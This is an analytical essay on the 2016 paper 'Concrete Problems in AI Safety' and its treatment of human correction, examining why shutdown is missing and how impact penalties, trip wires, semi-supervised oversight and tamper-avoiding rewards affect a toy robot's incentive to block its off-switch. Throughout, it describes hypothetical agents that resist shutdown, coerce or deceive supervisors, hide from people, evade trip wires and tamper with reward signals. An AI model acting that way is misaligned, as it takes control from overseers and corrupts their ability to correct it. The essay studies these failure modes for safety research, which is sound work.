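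Christiano was unsure about that last condition. An agent might have to pursue goals internally to predict what Hugh would approve of, and he thought the most important question to study next was probably whether designers could avoid this. If they could not, those internal goals might again give the agent reasons to resist shutdown. His essay suggests why he, one of the six authors, might have preferred to work on oversight, with shutdown as a by-product. It is not evidence of what the other five thought, and Christiano himself later wrote an essay about corrigibility, in 2017.

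### Why the authors may have left shutdown out

Perhaps the authors wanted to avoid being associated with film robots. The press had spent early June writing about kill switches, and a section on machines that resist being turned off would have invited more such coverage. Such topics were also unpopular among researchers. Conn recalled that speakers at that summer's White House meetings on AI often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei was pleased that journalists had presented his group as serious engineers and had avoided "alarmist" stories about Terminator robots.

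However, Amodei was describing how the press had reacted, and he said he was a little surprised by how well it had understood the paper, so his remark is weak evidence of what he had in mind when he wrote it. The paper also contains material at least as cinematic as an off-switch. Amodei and colleagues cite Bostrom's book on superintelligence and warn that an agent might coerce or harm a person to get its reward. Authors choosing topics to avoid comparisons with films would probably have cut that warning. A general wish to sound sober may have affected how much they wrote about shutdown, but there is no direct evidence that it kept shutdown off the list.

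Another possibility is that the authors left the subject to people who were already working on it. The interruptibility paper and the off-switch manuscript were new in 2016. The reference list of *Concrete Problems* shows that someone consulted Christiano's essays on 13 June, so the authors were still working on the text eight days before its release. They could easily have added a sentence about new research then, but hardly a sixth problem with its own literature review and experiments.

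This would explain why the authors decided late to mention shutdown briefly, but it does less to explain why they had not planned a section on it earlier. Armstrong's report on utility indifference appeared in 2010 and the corrigibility paper in 2014. A set of research priorities that both Steinhardt's essay and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cite already included corrigible systems as a goal. Steinhardt's 2015 list also omits shutdown, and he drew it up before either of the 2016 projects appeared.

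Amodei and colleagues also included subjects that other people were already studying. They describe safe exploration as arguably the most studied of their five problems, and they review a large body of earlier work on distributional shift. Amodei wanted to bring scattered research together, so two new papers on shutdown were a reason to include the topic.

A better explanation is that the systems of 2016 were simple. Few learning systems at the time could predict that an off-switch might stop them from completing their task. Holtman (2019) points out that designers can often make limited systems correctable by ordinary engineering. For example, they can fit a self-driving car with an emergency off-switch and ensure that the car can't damage the switch or stop a person from using it. He thought the problem became hard for artificial general intelligence. If ordinary engineering was enough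 for the systems of 2016, shutdown didn't fit well in a paper about problems relevant to systems of the time.

But the authors did not apply this standard strictly. They conceded that reward hacking "may not occur" in the relatively simple systems of the day, or that designers can often correct it without much harm, yet they made it the second of their five problems. They expected it to get worse with more complicated rewards and agents that act over longer periods. The same argument works for shutdown, though the evidence was weaker. Learning programs had already exploited glitches to win video games, but the authors had no comparable example of a program protecting its off-switch.

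An agent can also learn to avoid a switch without understanding it. If someone reaches for the box robot's switch in half of its practice runs, the robot earns an average of 6.5 points by leaving the switch alone and 9 by blocking it. A program that only recorded its average score for each choice would learn to block the switch. Understanding matters when an agent has to work out, before anyone has ever switched it off, that being switched off would lower its score.

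Researchers could have run an experiment like this in 2016, and others tested agents with an off-switch in small simulated grids the following year. In discussing safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues describe a suitable case, in which designers might program a robot helicopter so that a fixed routine overrides its learned behavior and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. An experiment could test whether the helicopter learns to avoid the override or to rely on it, which is the question Orseau and Armstrong studied. The limits of 2016 systems may explain why shutdown seemed less pressing than the other problems, but they did not prevent experiments on it.

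The explanation for the absence of shutdown that best fits the text is that the authors classified accidents by cause. They sort problems "according to where in the process things went wrong", and Amodei told Conn's listeners that, as a researcher, he found this a natural way to divide them up. Resistance to shutdown doesn't fit into one category because it can have several causes. The box robot might block its switch because its objective counts only boxes. It might do so because it can rarely check with people and wrongly concludes from their past approval of finished work that they would want it to carry on. Or it might have the right objective but mistake its operator for a child playing with the switch. Each of these causes belongs to a different one of the paper's three categories.

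The authors also treated deception and coercion as consequences of such failures. Their cleaning robot might hide from people so that they cannot tell it about new messes, and an agent might coerce the person who controls its reward. The paper presents both as examples of reward hacking, although each could reasonably have had its own heading. An author thinking in terms of causes would have had little reason to single out shutdown.

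This explanation also has weaknesses. "Negative side effects" is the name of a consequence, and the underlying mistake is an objective that ignores most of the environment. The authors could have named a problem after resistance to shutdown in the same way. They could also have chosen a scheme with an obvious place for it. In a MIRI research agenda that is also about machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) divide the subject into giving a system the right objective and making it tolerate mistakes in its objective. An off-switch is a way of tolerating mistakes, so it fits the second category, which explicitly includes avoiding both large side effects and bad incentives.

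Sorting problems by cause therefore explains why shutdown has no heading of its own better than it explains why shutdown gets only one sentence. The authors could have discussed shutdown at length under one of their five problems, as they did with wireheading. The simplicity of 2016 systems probably better explains why they didn't.

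## What did human correction become in the paper's five problems?

Outside the section on side effects, Amodei and colleagues mostly treat human correction as scarce information. People score an agent's work, answer its questions, approve its riskier experiments and rescue it when an experiment goes wrong, but they can't do any of this as often as a learning system would need. The possibility of an agent resisting correction comes up in only a handful of passages, mostly about reward hacking.

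| Problem | What a person does | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Gives rewards, watches for cheating, stops the agent | The agent may deceive, avoid or coerce the person |
| Scalable oversight | Judges a small share of the agent's work in detail | Detailed judgement takes hours |
| Safe exploration | Approves risky actions, or takes over after a bad one | The agent may act too often or too fast |
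| Distributional shift | Helps when the system meets something unfamiliar | The system may not notice, or may have no time to ask |

### People in the reward loop

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple case of reward hacking. An agent learning a boat-racing game found that it could score highly by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, though it lost every race. This is the sort of agent that, in the 2016 paper's words, "won't be inclined to stop", because its score doesn't show that anything is wrong.

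In the simple systems of 2016, correcting such failures was mostly ordinary maintenance. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an advertising system with an obviously broken feedback loop. Its engineers either catch the fault in testing or lose some revenue to bad results and then replace the system. Nothing in the system interferes with these corrections.

When a person supplies the reward, the agent can raise its reward by controlling that person, which is why the paper warns about coercion. In the shutdown problem, the box-carrying robot does best if its operator stays away from the switch, but an agent that coerces its supervisor needs the supervisor to keep giving rewards. It therefore has a reason to control how the supervisor corrects it and to keep that correction going.

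One proposed defence is for designers to train a reward function in advance from examples and then freeze it, so that nothing the agent does can influence it. Amodei and colleagues point out that the reward function then can't learn anything further. Freezing it would therefore also make it harder for the designers to correct a mistake they found later.

Another proposal keeps people as judges. A second learning system would search for situations that the agent rates highly but a person rates poorly, so the agent would face an active opponent instead of a fixed formula that it can probe for weaknesses. The proposal works only if the second system is more powerful than the agent, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that the paper does not explain.

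### Trip wires and variable indifference

A trip wire is a weakness that designers plant on purpose. It should look plausible, but an agent with the right values should leave it alone. For instance, the cleaning robot's designers might give the robot the ability to edit the file that counts the messes it has cleaned. If the robot edits the file, a monitoring system sounds an alarm and stops the robot at once.

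Amodei and colleagues did not think trip wires would solve reward hacking, but hoped they might reduce the risk or at least help with diagnosis. They worried that a sufficiently capable agent could recognize a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere. That would also make it hard to interpret a trip wire that didn't go off. Suppose designers think there is a 20% chance that their agent will hack its reward if it can, and that such an agent would set off the trip wire nine times in ten. If the trip wire doesn't go off, the chance falls to about 2%. But if such an agent could spot trip wires well enough to set them off only one time in ten, the chance would fall only to about 18%.

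Trip wires can alert people to an agent's misbehaviour, which they need to know about before they can decide to stop it. An off-switch doesn't provide that warning. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Arnold and Scheutz's argument that detecting misbehaviour as early as possible is an essential part of corrigibility, since an agent could otherwise do serious harm before anyone used the equipment for correcting it. The 2016 proposal offers a way to detect misbehaviour but assumes that someone can then stop the agent.

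*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) changes the incentive by proposing an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent works out how to escape human control, it shuts itself down without harming anyone, which serves as a trip wire for dangerous capabilities. The agent has no reason to avoid the trip wire because it wants to be shut down. However, it may have a reason to manipulate people into switching it off. Soares and colleagues saw the same danger in rewarding an agent too much for shutting down, but *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

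"Variable indifference" comes closer to the theory of off-switches. An agent with this property tries to optimise some features of the world but not others. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximises its reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate human behaviour. They describe this as routing the agent's optimisation around certain parts of its environment.

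For the box robot, the protected variable could be whether its operator reaches for the switch. The robot would carry boxes efficiently but would not try to prevent or provoke this. These are two of the properties that *Utility indifference* requires of an agent with an off-switch. Amodei and colleagues write that a true solution would have uses "throughout safety" and relate it to side effects and counterfactual reasoning, but not to shutdown.

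"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identifies a difficulty that also applies to switches. Designers have to protect the variable they care about, but it is easy to protect a partial or distorted version of it instead. For example, a robot that is indifferent to whether anyone touches the switch might still have a reason to lock the door to the switch's room if the designers' definition of "touching the switch" doesn't cover doors.

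The 2016 paper gave variable indifference a paragraph in a list of approaches to reward hacking, and later work made the idea more precise. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes utility indifference, which compensates the agent for a shutdown instruction, from "causal indifference", in which the agent evaluates its options as if it couldn't influence the instruction. A causally indifferent agent doesn't try to affect what people tell it, but it does prepare for whatever they might say. The box robot, for example, might avoid loads that it couldn't put down quickly. *Human Control* nevertheless concludes that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system the incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

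### Learning from a few careful judgements

Scalable oversight is the problem in which human judgement matters most. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the cleaning robot's real objective might be how happy its user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can do that after every practice run, so the designers have to use signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether the floor is visibly dirty. A careful inspection would reveal problems that these signals don't.

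The main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent practises in episodes, each a complete attempt at the task, but sees its true reward on only a small fraction of them. In the version that trains a reward predictor, learning goes as follows:

1. The agent completes many episodes, and a person evaluates a few of them carefully.
2. A predictor learns from those few how the events of an episode relate to the reward.
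3. The predictor estimates the reward for the remaining episodes, and its less certain estimates carry less weight.
4. The agent improves its behaviour using the true and the estimated rewards together, then practises again.

The agent's performance still depends on the true reward in every episode, including those nobody inspected. In the "active" version, which the paper describes as the most interesting, the agent also chooses which episodes to ask about. It might learn to recognise important events and request the reward for those, because asking about uneventful cleaning would waste the person's time.

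Suppose an ordinary learner needs 1,000 evaluated episodes to master a task. If it sees the reward on only 10% of its episodes and ignores the rest, it has to play 10,000. The goal of the semi-supervised version is to master the task in not many more than 1,000 episodes, with about 100 of them evaluated. If each evaluation takes a person three hours, that means 300 hours of human work instead of 3,000.

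The agent can learn from fewer evaluations because it can still use unevaluated episodes to learn how its environment behaves and to look for substitutes that are easier to measure than the full reward. The cleaning robot might first discover that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection quite well, and later that looking for dirt takes even less effort and is almost as good. It also has to learn when each substitute stops being reliable.

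Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with very simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart or swinging up a pendulum. The experimenters would show the agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes and measure whether it learned nearly as quickly as an agent that saw every reward. They thought success was quite likely. Atari games would come next, where an agent might ask how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up. After that, the experimenters would try tasks such as robot walking, with people giving the rewards directly.

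Other researchers soon took up this line of work. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, published in December 2016, limits the reward by setting instead of by episode. The reward is available in a small set of situations, and the agent has to succeed in a larger set where nobody can measure it. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) trains the reward function on labels for individual steps of some demonstrations, and one variant gives every unlabelled step a reward of zero. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes a public tool with a reward predictor and a web page where people give occasional feedback. The tool is related to later systems trained on human preferences.

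Amodei and colleagues also expected this kind of training to favour transparency. Between careful evaluations, the agent relies on easily obtained signals, such as the user's reaction to the room, which help it only while they predict what a careful evaluation would find. If the robot sweeps a mess under the rug, the user looks pleased but the true reward is low, so the robot can learn less from the user's expression about how well it is doing. A robot that needs as much of this feedback as it can get therefore has a reason to let the user see what it has done.

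The argument is sensible, but it depends on the rare evaluations being reliable, as the paper acknowledges. If a three-hour inspection never includes lifting the rug, the robot earns more true reward by hiding the mess and has no reason to reveal it. The predictor is also a weak point. In discussing reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues warn that a learned reward function may give absurdly high values to some unusual situations. An agent that trains mostly on a predictor's estimates has an incentive to find such situations, and nobody checks 90% of its episodes.

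"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests using a hierarchy of agents to make limited human oversight go further. A top-level agent makes a few abstract decisions, such as which room to clean, and delegates the details to sub-agents that it rewards itself, so people have to judge only the top-level agent. In a footnote, the paper notes that the sub-agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, much as the top-level agent might not serve the human's, and calls this "an intriguing analogy."

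### Asking before acting

In safe exploration, people try to prevent mistakes before they happen. A learning agent sometimes has to try actions whose results it can't predict, and Amodei and colleagues consider having a person check the dangerous ones first. But the agent may need too many checks, or act too fast for a person to judge its actions. For example, an agent that takes ten actions per second and flags 1% of them would need 360 checks an hour. At thirty seconds each, those checks would take a person three hours.

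The agent must therefore judge well which actions are risky enough to ask about. It also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. A cleaning robot can usually stand still, but a helicopter can't just stop. Soares and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with shutdown. Their model assumes that the programmers can describe what shutting down safely involves. They admit that this assumption is unrealistic and that describing safe shutdown is itself a hard problem.

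A "trusted policy", a way of behaving that the designers already know to be safe, could reduce the number of questions. Designers combine it with a model of the environment, and the agent may try any action from which the policy is expected to recover. A helicopter, for example, may dive as long as there is time to pull out. A similar proposal lets a quadcopter explore freely when it is far enough from the ground for a person or another program to rescue it.

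The rescue is a case of correction, since somebody takes control from the agent mid-task. The paper considers only whether the quadcopter is high enough to leave time for a rescue, and doesn't discuss what it learns from being rescued. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) later provided test environments of the general kind the paper had called for, and measured how well algorithms avoid serious mistakes while they learn.

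Under distributional shift, human correction depends on the system first noticing that it may be wrong. Amodei and colleagues say that a system in unfamiliar conditions should often perform well, and should know when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person for help. They mention a medical classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that nobody flags the case for a doctor, even though one was available and would have corrected the mistake.

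A system that detects unfamiliar conditions must still decide what to do next. When its output has many connected parts, such as a full analysis of a sentence, it may be unclear what to ask a person, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites methods for keeping a system within reach of a known safe policy, but as far as its authors knew, nobody had yet combined them with methods for detecting unfamiliar conditions. An agent may also be able to get more information itself, by moving closer to a speaker it can't hear or trying a doubtful chemical reaction on a small scale first.

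Taylor et al. gave this subject a similar place in their agenda, published the same year. Their first topic is how to train systems to detect cases that the training data leaves highly ambiguous and notify people of them. Another, "informed oversight", is how to train an agent to take actions that help its overseer judge its performance accurately. MIRI's researchers therefore worked on getting information to human overseers as well as on corrigibility.

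Safe exploration and distributional shift share a weakness, because in both the system decides when a person gets involved. Amodei and colleagues discuss at length how the system might decide badly through ignorance, and propose experiments to reduce that, such as training a speech recogniser whose confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech. They don't discuss a system that recognises a risky action and has a reason not to report it.

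### Accepting correction and supplying feedback

Corrigibility concerns whether an agent will accept correction it has a reason to resist. Most of the 2016 paper is about how to get limited human judgement to an agent early enough to guide it. The two are easy to confuse because the same human act can serve both purposes. An operator who switches off the box robot stops it and also gives it evidence of what the operator thinks of its work.

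An agent that treats shutdown purely as information will obey only when the information convinces it that stopping is better. Suppose the boxes are either all good, worth +1 each to the operator, or all harmful, worth −1 each, and the robot starts 90% confident that they are good. It believes that the operator reaches for the switch 5% of the time if boxes are good and 95% of the time if they are harmful. When the operator reaches for it after the third box, the robot's probability that boxes are harmful rises from 10% to 68%. The seven remaining boxes are now worth a total of about −2.5 points on average, so the robot stops.

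But if the robot starts out 99% confident that the boxes are harmless, the same reach for the off switch raises the estimated chance of harm only to 16%. The expected value of the remaining boxes is still about +4.7, so the robot has a reason to carry on. If its programmers forgot to include the possibility of harmful boxes, no number of attempts to switch it off would give it a reason to stop.

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made this argument about agents that learn what people value. He described scenarios in which errors in the agent's reward model remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands, and concluded that researchers should also consider systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions. The objection matters because people most need an off-switch when they have made a mistake in building the agent, and the same mistake may lead the agent to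 ignore the switch.

Soares and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2015. An agent is designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction and learns from them what satisfies them. Its programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can tell it that they are dissatisfied. The agent might use their feedback to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist any attempt to turn it off and stop it drugging people. The feedback changes the agent's behaviour only by helping it pursue the mistaken goal its designers gave it.

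This is why corrigibility researchers treat accepting correction as a separate goal. At a workshop, Nayebi (2026) restated the 2015 conditions and presented corrigibility as an alternative to specifying all of human value.

Amodei and colleagues mention resistance in several places. Besides the shutdown sentence, they describe a cleaning robot that hides from people, an agent that coerces its supervisor, one that won't stop hacking its reward and one that sees through a trip wire. All four examples belong to reward hacking. Nothing similar appears under safe exploration or distributional shift, where the obstacles are ignorance and lack of time.

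Scalable oversight includes one case of an agent that can tamper with its feedback, in an extension of the Atari experiment. The agent learns mainly from the score on the screen, and the experimenters let it change the displayed score without changing the real one. This is a good test of whether a few true rewards can stop an agent from corrupting its main source of feedback. Because the paper recast correction as feedback, anyone with a game simulator could run this test in 2016 and see whether the agent cheated. Each human judgement also becomes training data for ordinary learning methods. Even researchers with no interest in safety had a reason to do the work, because the paper says better semi-supervised learning would probably be useful for reinforcement learning in general.

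In the same experiment, the agent can tamper with the display but not the true score, and the approach assumes this limit. If the agent could alter both, the true rewards would no longer reveal that the display was false.

Everitt and colleagues worked out mathematically how much protection of this kind an agent needs. Their model separates the true reward from the reward the agent observes, which may be corrupt in some states. For instance, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it would get no evidence that the reward it observes in the shower is wrong. If the robot can ask about the shower while it is in the kitchen, it can learn the shower's true reward.

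"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) proved that an agent can learn the true reward if, for every state, it can get a judgement either from a state known to be free of corruption or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. If only one state could be corrupt, judgements from three states are enough, because at least two of them will be correct. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning can meet the first condition if a person evaluates the agent's behaviour in the laboratory. Without some such limit on corruption, no agent can be sure of doing well, since it can't tell a false reward from a true one.

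The proof also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Its guarantee of good performance applies to an agent that is already trying to maximise the true reward and treats what it observes as evidence. Such an agent benefits from going back to the laboratory, while one that had settled on the shower would have a reason to stay away. Everitt and colleagues add that a supervisor's errors probably call for different assumptions from a faulty sensor, and the same would presumably hold for a supervisor whom the agent had deceived or threatened.

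*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a later method that tries to remove the reward for tampering. The agent chooses one action to perform, independently chooses an action to ask about, and learns only from the answer. For example, an agent might be able to tidy a room, which a person rates 1, or tamper with the rating system, which a person would rate 0 but which makes every rating come out as 10. An ordinary learner gets 1 for tidying and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the agent instead performs each action half the time and independently asks about each half the time, tidying is rated 10 when the agent has tampered and 1 when it hasn't, for an average of 5.5. Tampering is rated 10 or 0 in the same two cases, for an average of 5, so the agent learns to tidy.

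The improvement holds only if the tampering is crude. If the agent could rig the system to give 10 to tampering and 0 to tidying, the averages would be 5 for tampering and 0.5 for tidying, and the agent would learn to tamper.

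## Would an agent that avoids side effects let itself be switched off?

An agent that avoids side effects would not reliably let itself be switched off. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes several ways to prevent side effects, and they affect shutdown differently. An impact penalty can lead an agent to accept shutdown or to resist it more strongly, depending on the baseline its designers choose. A penalty on influence can give an agent a reason to switch itself off. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the method that the paper connects to shutdown, gives an agent a reason to leave the switch alone, but that reason comes from the agent's uncertainty about what people want rather than from a limit on how much it changes the world.

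### Comparing the world with a baseline

An impact penalty takes points away from an agent for changing its environment. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

reward = task reward − λ × *d*(current state, baseline)

The baseline is the state the designers treat as normal, *d* measures how far the current state is from it, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that distance counts.

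The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. As Amodei and colleagues warned, penalizing differences from that state makes an agent resist changes that it didn't cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built a small simulation of this problem in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with this penalty may take the dish off the belt.

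A person pressing an off-switch also changes the world from its starting state. Suppose the box-carrying robot's penalty depends only on whether it is on or off. The robot loses λ points for each step in which its status differs from the baseline, and blocking the switch carries no penalty in itself. As before, the robot earns one point per box for up to ten steps, and someone reaches for the switch after step 3.

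The robot starts switched on. If it accepts shutdown, it is off for seven steps and scores 3 − 7λ. If it blocks the switch, it stays on and scores 10. Blocking therefore gains it 7 points without a penalty and 14 points when λ is 1. At that setting, a penalty meant to make the robot more careful doubles its incentive to resist shutdown.

Amodei and colleagues suggest a limited "budget" of impact as an alternative to a preference for low impact, but it can have the same result. With a budget of five units and the same baseline, the robot can't accept shutdown without exceeding its budget, since being off for seven steps uses seven units.

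These results assume that the penalty doesn't measure blocking. If the robot also loses λ for each step in which its switch is broken, blocking scores 10 − 7λ, and its advantage is again 7 points. If a broken switch is penalized twice as much as an inactive robot, blocking scores 10 − 14λ, and the robot accepts shutdown once λ is at least 1. A starting-state penalty can therefore protect a switch, as Krakovna and colleagues saw in one test, but only if it counts a disabled switch as a worse change than a stopped robot.

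Amodei and colleagues wrote that the way designers represent the world could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as constantly changing. Designers face the same kind of choice in how they represent a robot that has stopped.

### Comparing the agent with an idle one

The 2016 paper's more sophisticated baseline is what would have happened if the agent had acted very passively, for instance by standing still. This baseline removes the agent's reason to interfere with the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. Whether it also removes the reason to interfere with the switch depends on why somebody is pressing it.

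Suppose a caretaker switches off every robot in the building after step 3, whatever the robots are doing. An idle robot would have been off from then on, so a robot that accepts shutdown matches the baseline and scores 3. A robot that blocks shutdown differs from the baseline for seven steps and scores 10 − 7λ. The two scores are equal when λ is 1, and accepting scores higher when λ is greater than 1.

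If the caretaker reaches for the switch only because the robot has been knocking over shelves, nobody would have switched off an idle robot. The robot is therefore still on in the baseline, so being off counts as impact again. Accepting shutdown scores 3 − 7λ and blocking it scores 10, as they do when the baseline is the starting state. This is a serious weakness because the switch is meant for stopping a robot that misbehaves.

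Doing nothing can also mean that the system was never turned on, which Naiff and Goel (2023) describe in *Low-impact agency* as one of the earlier definitions. In this baseline, the box robot is off for all ten steps, so it gets a penalty of λ for every step it works.

| Baseline | Score for accepting | Score for blocking | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3 | 10 | Blocks |
| Starting state | 3 − 7λ | 10 | Blocks, and gains more by it as λ rises |
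| Standing idle, planned switch-off | 3 | 10 − 7λ | Accepts once λ is at least 1 |
| Standing idle, switch-off because of misbehaviour | 3 − 7λ | 10 | Blocks, and gains more by it as λ rises |
| Never turned on | 3 − 3λ | 10 − 10λ | Accepts once λ is at least 1, but then gains nothing by working |

A later proposal, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that this baseline is meant to account for how other agents, including people, respond to what the agent does. One such response is a caretaker reaching for the switch because of the broken shelves. Once the caretaker is reaching for it, the robot will be switched off if it does nothing. From then on, accepting shutdown therefore incurs no penalty, even though the robot's own actions led to it.

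The penalty for blocking the switch depends on how far into the future acting is compared with doing nothing. If the comparison covers only the next step, the robot is penalized by λ only once, because after that its switch no longer works and it would stay on whether it acted or not. Blocking then scores 10 − λ, so λ has to reach 7 before the robot accepts shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues describe comparing the whole futures that follow from acting and from doing nothing as a general remedy for delayed effects. With that comparison, the robot receives a penalty of 7λ when it blocks the switch, and the threshold for λ falls back to 1.

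Even this version can fail if the penalty measures only whether the robot is on. The robot could disable its switch at the start, before it has given anyone a reason to press it. The penalty for doing so is zero, because a robot that then stood idle would stay on whether or not it had disabled the switch. When the robot later knocks over the shelves, the caretaker presses the switch and nothing happens, so the robot carries all ten boxes.

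The obvious fix is to measure whether the off switch works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this with a variable that is 1 if a human command would shut the agent down and 0 if it wouldn't. The agent loses points for any action it expects to change this variable.

But Nayebi's design relies on rewarding deference directly, rather than on low impact, to secure shutdown. It has five separate objectives, weighted so that earlier ones dominate later ones: deferring to people, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The first objective gives the agent +1 for waiting for a human decision and −1 for either acting alone or switching itself off.

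### Measuring distance and setting λ

Practical penalties use broader measures than whether the robot is on or off. Krakovna and colleagues' "relative reachability" averages, over every possible state of the world, how much harder the agent has made that state to reach compared with the baseline. A robot that is off can reach almost nothing, so shutdown counts as a very large change even if nobody listed it as one.

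However, relative reachability counts only losses. In the planned switch-off, the baseline robot is off and can reach almost nothing, while a robot that blocks its switch can still go anywhere. The robot that blocks its switch has gained options and lost none, so it receives no penalty. A related measure, attainable utility, is based on how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, and in its usual form it counts gains as well as losses. It would penalise the robot for blocking its switch, but also for gaining abilities that it needs for useful work.

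Designers also have to choose λ. In the planned switch-off, suppose the robot loses λ for each box it moves, because moving a box is a change too. Each box is then worth 1 − λ. The robot accepts shutdown once λ reaches ½, but it stops carrying boxes once λ reaches 1. If each box earns 5 points instead of 1, the workable range is between 2.5 and 5, so a λ that suits one task can fail on another.

Lindner and colleagues argue that there may be no workable value of λ in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. The agent either does nothing or is penalized so little that it causes the side effects anyway. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system adjusts as it runs, and guarantees a limit on how often violations occur. It describes corrigibility as related work, separate from avoiding side effects.

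Fixing another flaw in the idle baseline can create a new reason for the agent to resist shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the flaw with an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

One proposed solution is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has an incentive to prevent shutdown. A box-carrying robot rewarded this way would have reason to guard its off switch even when no boxes were left to carry.

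### When stopping is dangerous

Amodei and colleagues noted that passive behaviour isn't easy to define. They wrote that suddenly stopping "may be anything but passive", as when a robot is carrying a heavy box. If the robot's motors go limp, the box may land on somebody's foot.

The same is true of driving. A car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash, as Lindner and colleagues note. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, because the system may have taken over from a human driver while the car was moving. Krakovna and colleagues add that a dangerous baseline can hide other damage. Doing nothing on a winding road always leads to a crash, so a stepwise penalty wouldn't count coffee the agent spills in the car.

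"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" assumes that the agent can do nothing, and defines this as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. When doing nothing is dangerous, so is switching the agent off, and a penalty on harmful changes may count against accepting shutdown.

Suppose the planned switch-off comes while the box robot is holding its fourth box, so accepting means dropping the box. An idle robot would never have picked it up, so any damage from the drop is a difference from the baseline. If the damage counts as much as five steps of having the wrong status, accepting scores 3 − 5λ and blocking scores 10 − 7λ. The robot now accepts only if λ is at least 3.5. If the damage counts as much as seven steps or more, the robot won't accept at any value of λ.

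The robot would be right that dropping the box is harmful. Its operator presumably wants it to put the box down and then stop. But unless its designers specify what an orderly shutdown looks like, the formula doesn't distinguish a two-second delay to put the box down from a refusal to stop until all the boxes are gone. An agent may also choose plans that are harmless only if it finishes them, such as balancing a tall stack of boxes, which makes switching it off more harmful.

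Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing the do-nothing baseline with a policy that designers know to be safe, even if it isn't very good at the task, and looking for improvements to it. For the robot, this could be "put down whatever you are holding and stand still". Designers could include leaving the switch alone in such a policy, but they would then have specified the right response to shutdown by hand, which a general penalty on side effects was supposed to make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues also warn that writing a safe policy takes expert knowledge and time, and isn't always feasible. They consider safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control an unsolved problem.

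### Learned penalties and limits on influence

A penalty that a system learns from many tasks might work better. Amodei and colleagues proposed training the part that avoids side effects separately from the part that does the task, so that designers could move it from one robot to another. Leaving off-switches alone seems a good behaviour to transfer this way, because it matters as much for a painting robot as for a factory robot. But the system would learn it only if its training included people using off-switches, not just vases it could break, and somebody penalised it for getting in their way.

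The paper's proposal to penalise influence uses a measure called empowerment. This is the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how precisely the agent could control what happens next. If a robot has eight possible moves that lead to eight distinguishable results, its empowerment is 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and a key to the door raises it. Other researchers had used empowerment as a reward to make agents explore, but Amodei and colleagues considered subtracting it from the reward.

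This penalty does favour shutdown, since a robot that is off has no control over anything, but it favours shutdown too much. Suppose the box robot has 3 bits of empowerment while it is on and loses λ of reward for each bit at every step. A step of work is then worth 1 − 3λ. If λ is below ⅓, the robot still gains by blocking the switch. If λ is above ⅓, it does best by being off from the start, which violates Soares and colleagues' condition against causing its own shutdown. Standing idle wouldn't avoid the penalty, because empowerment measures what the robot could do, whether or not it does it. No value of λ makes the robot prefer to work until someone presses the switch and then prefer to stop.

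Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the idea wouldn't quite work as written, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, not how large its effects are. An agent that can press a button to cut the electricity to a million homes gains at most one bit of empowerment, since it can only choose whether to press it. A robot's choice of whether to block its off-switch also adds at most one bit, however large the consequences.

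"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also gives a counterexample in the other direction. If someone writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, because its actions determine exactly what is written. An operator who keeps a detailed log would therefore increase the robot's penalty and give it a reason to work unobserved. The paper also warns that an agent might destroy a vase to remove its option of breaking it later. By the same reasoning, a robot might break its off-switch so that it no longer had a choice about whether the switch worked.

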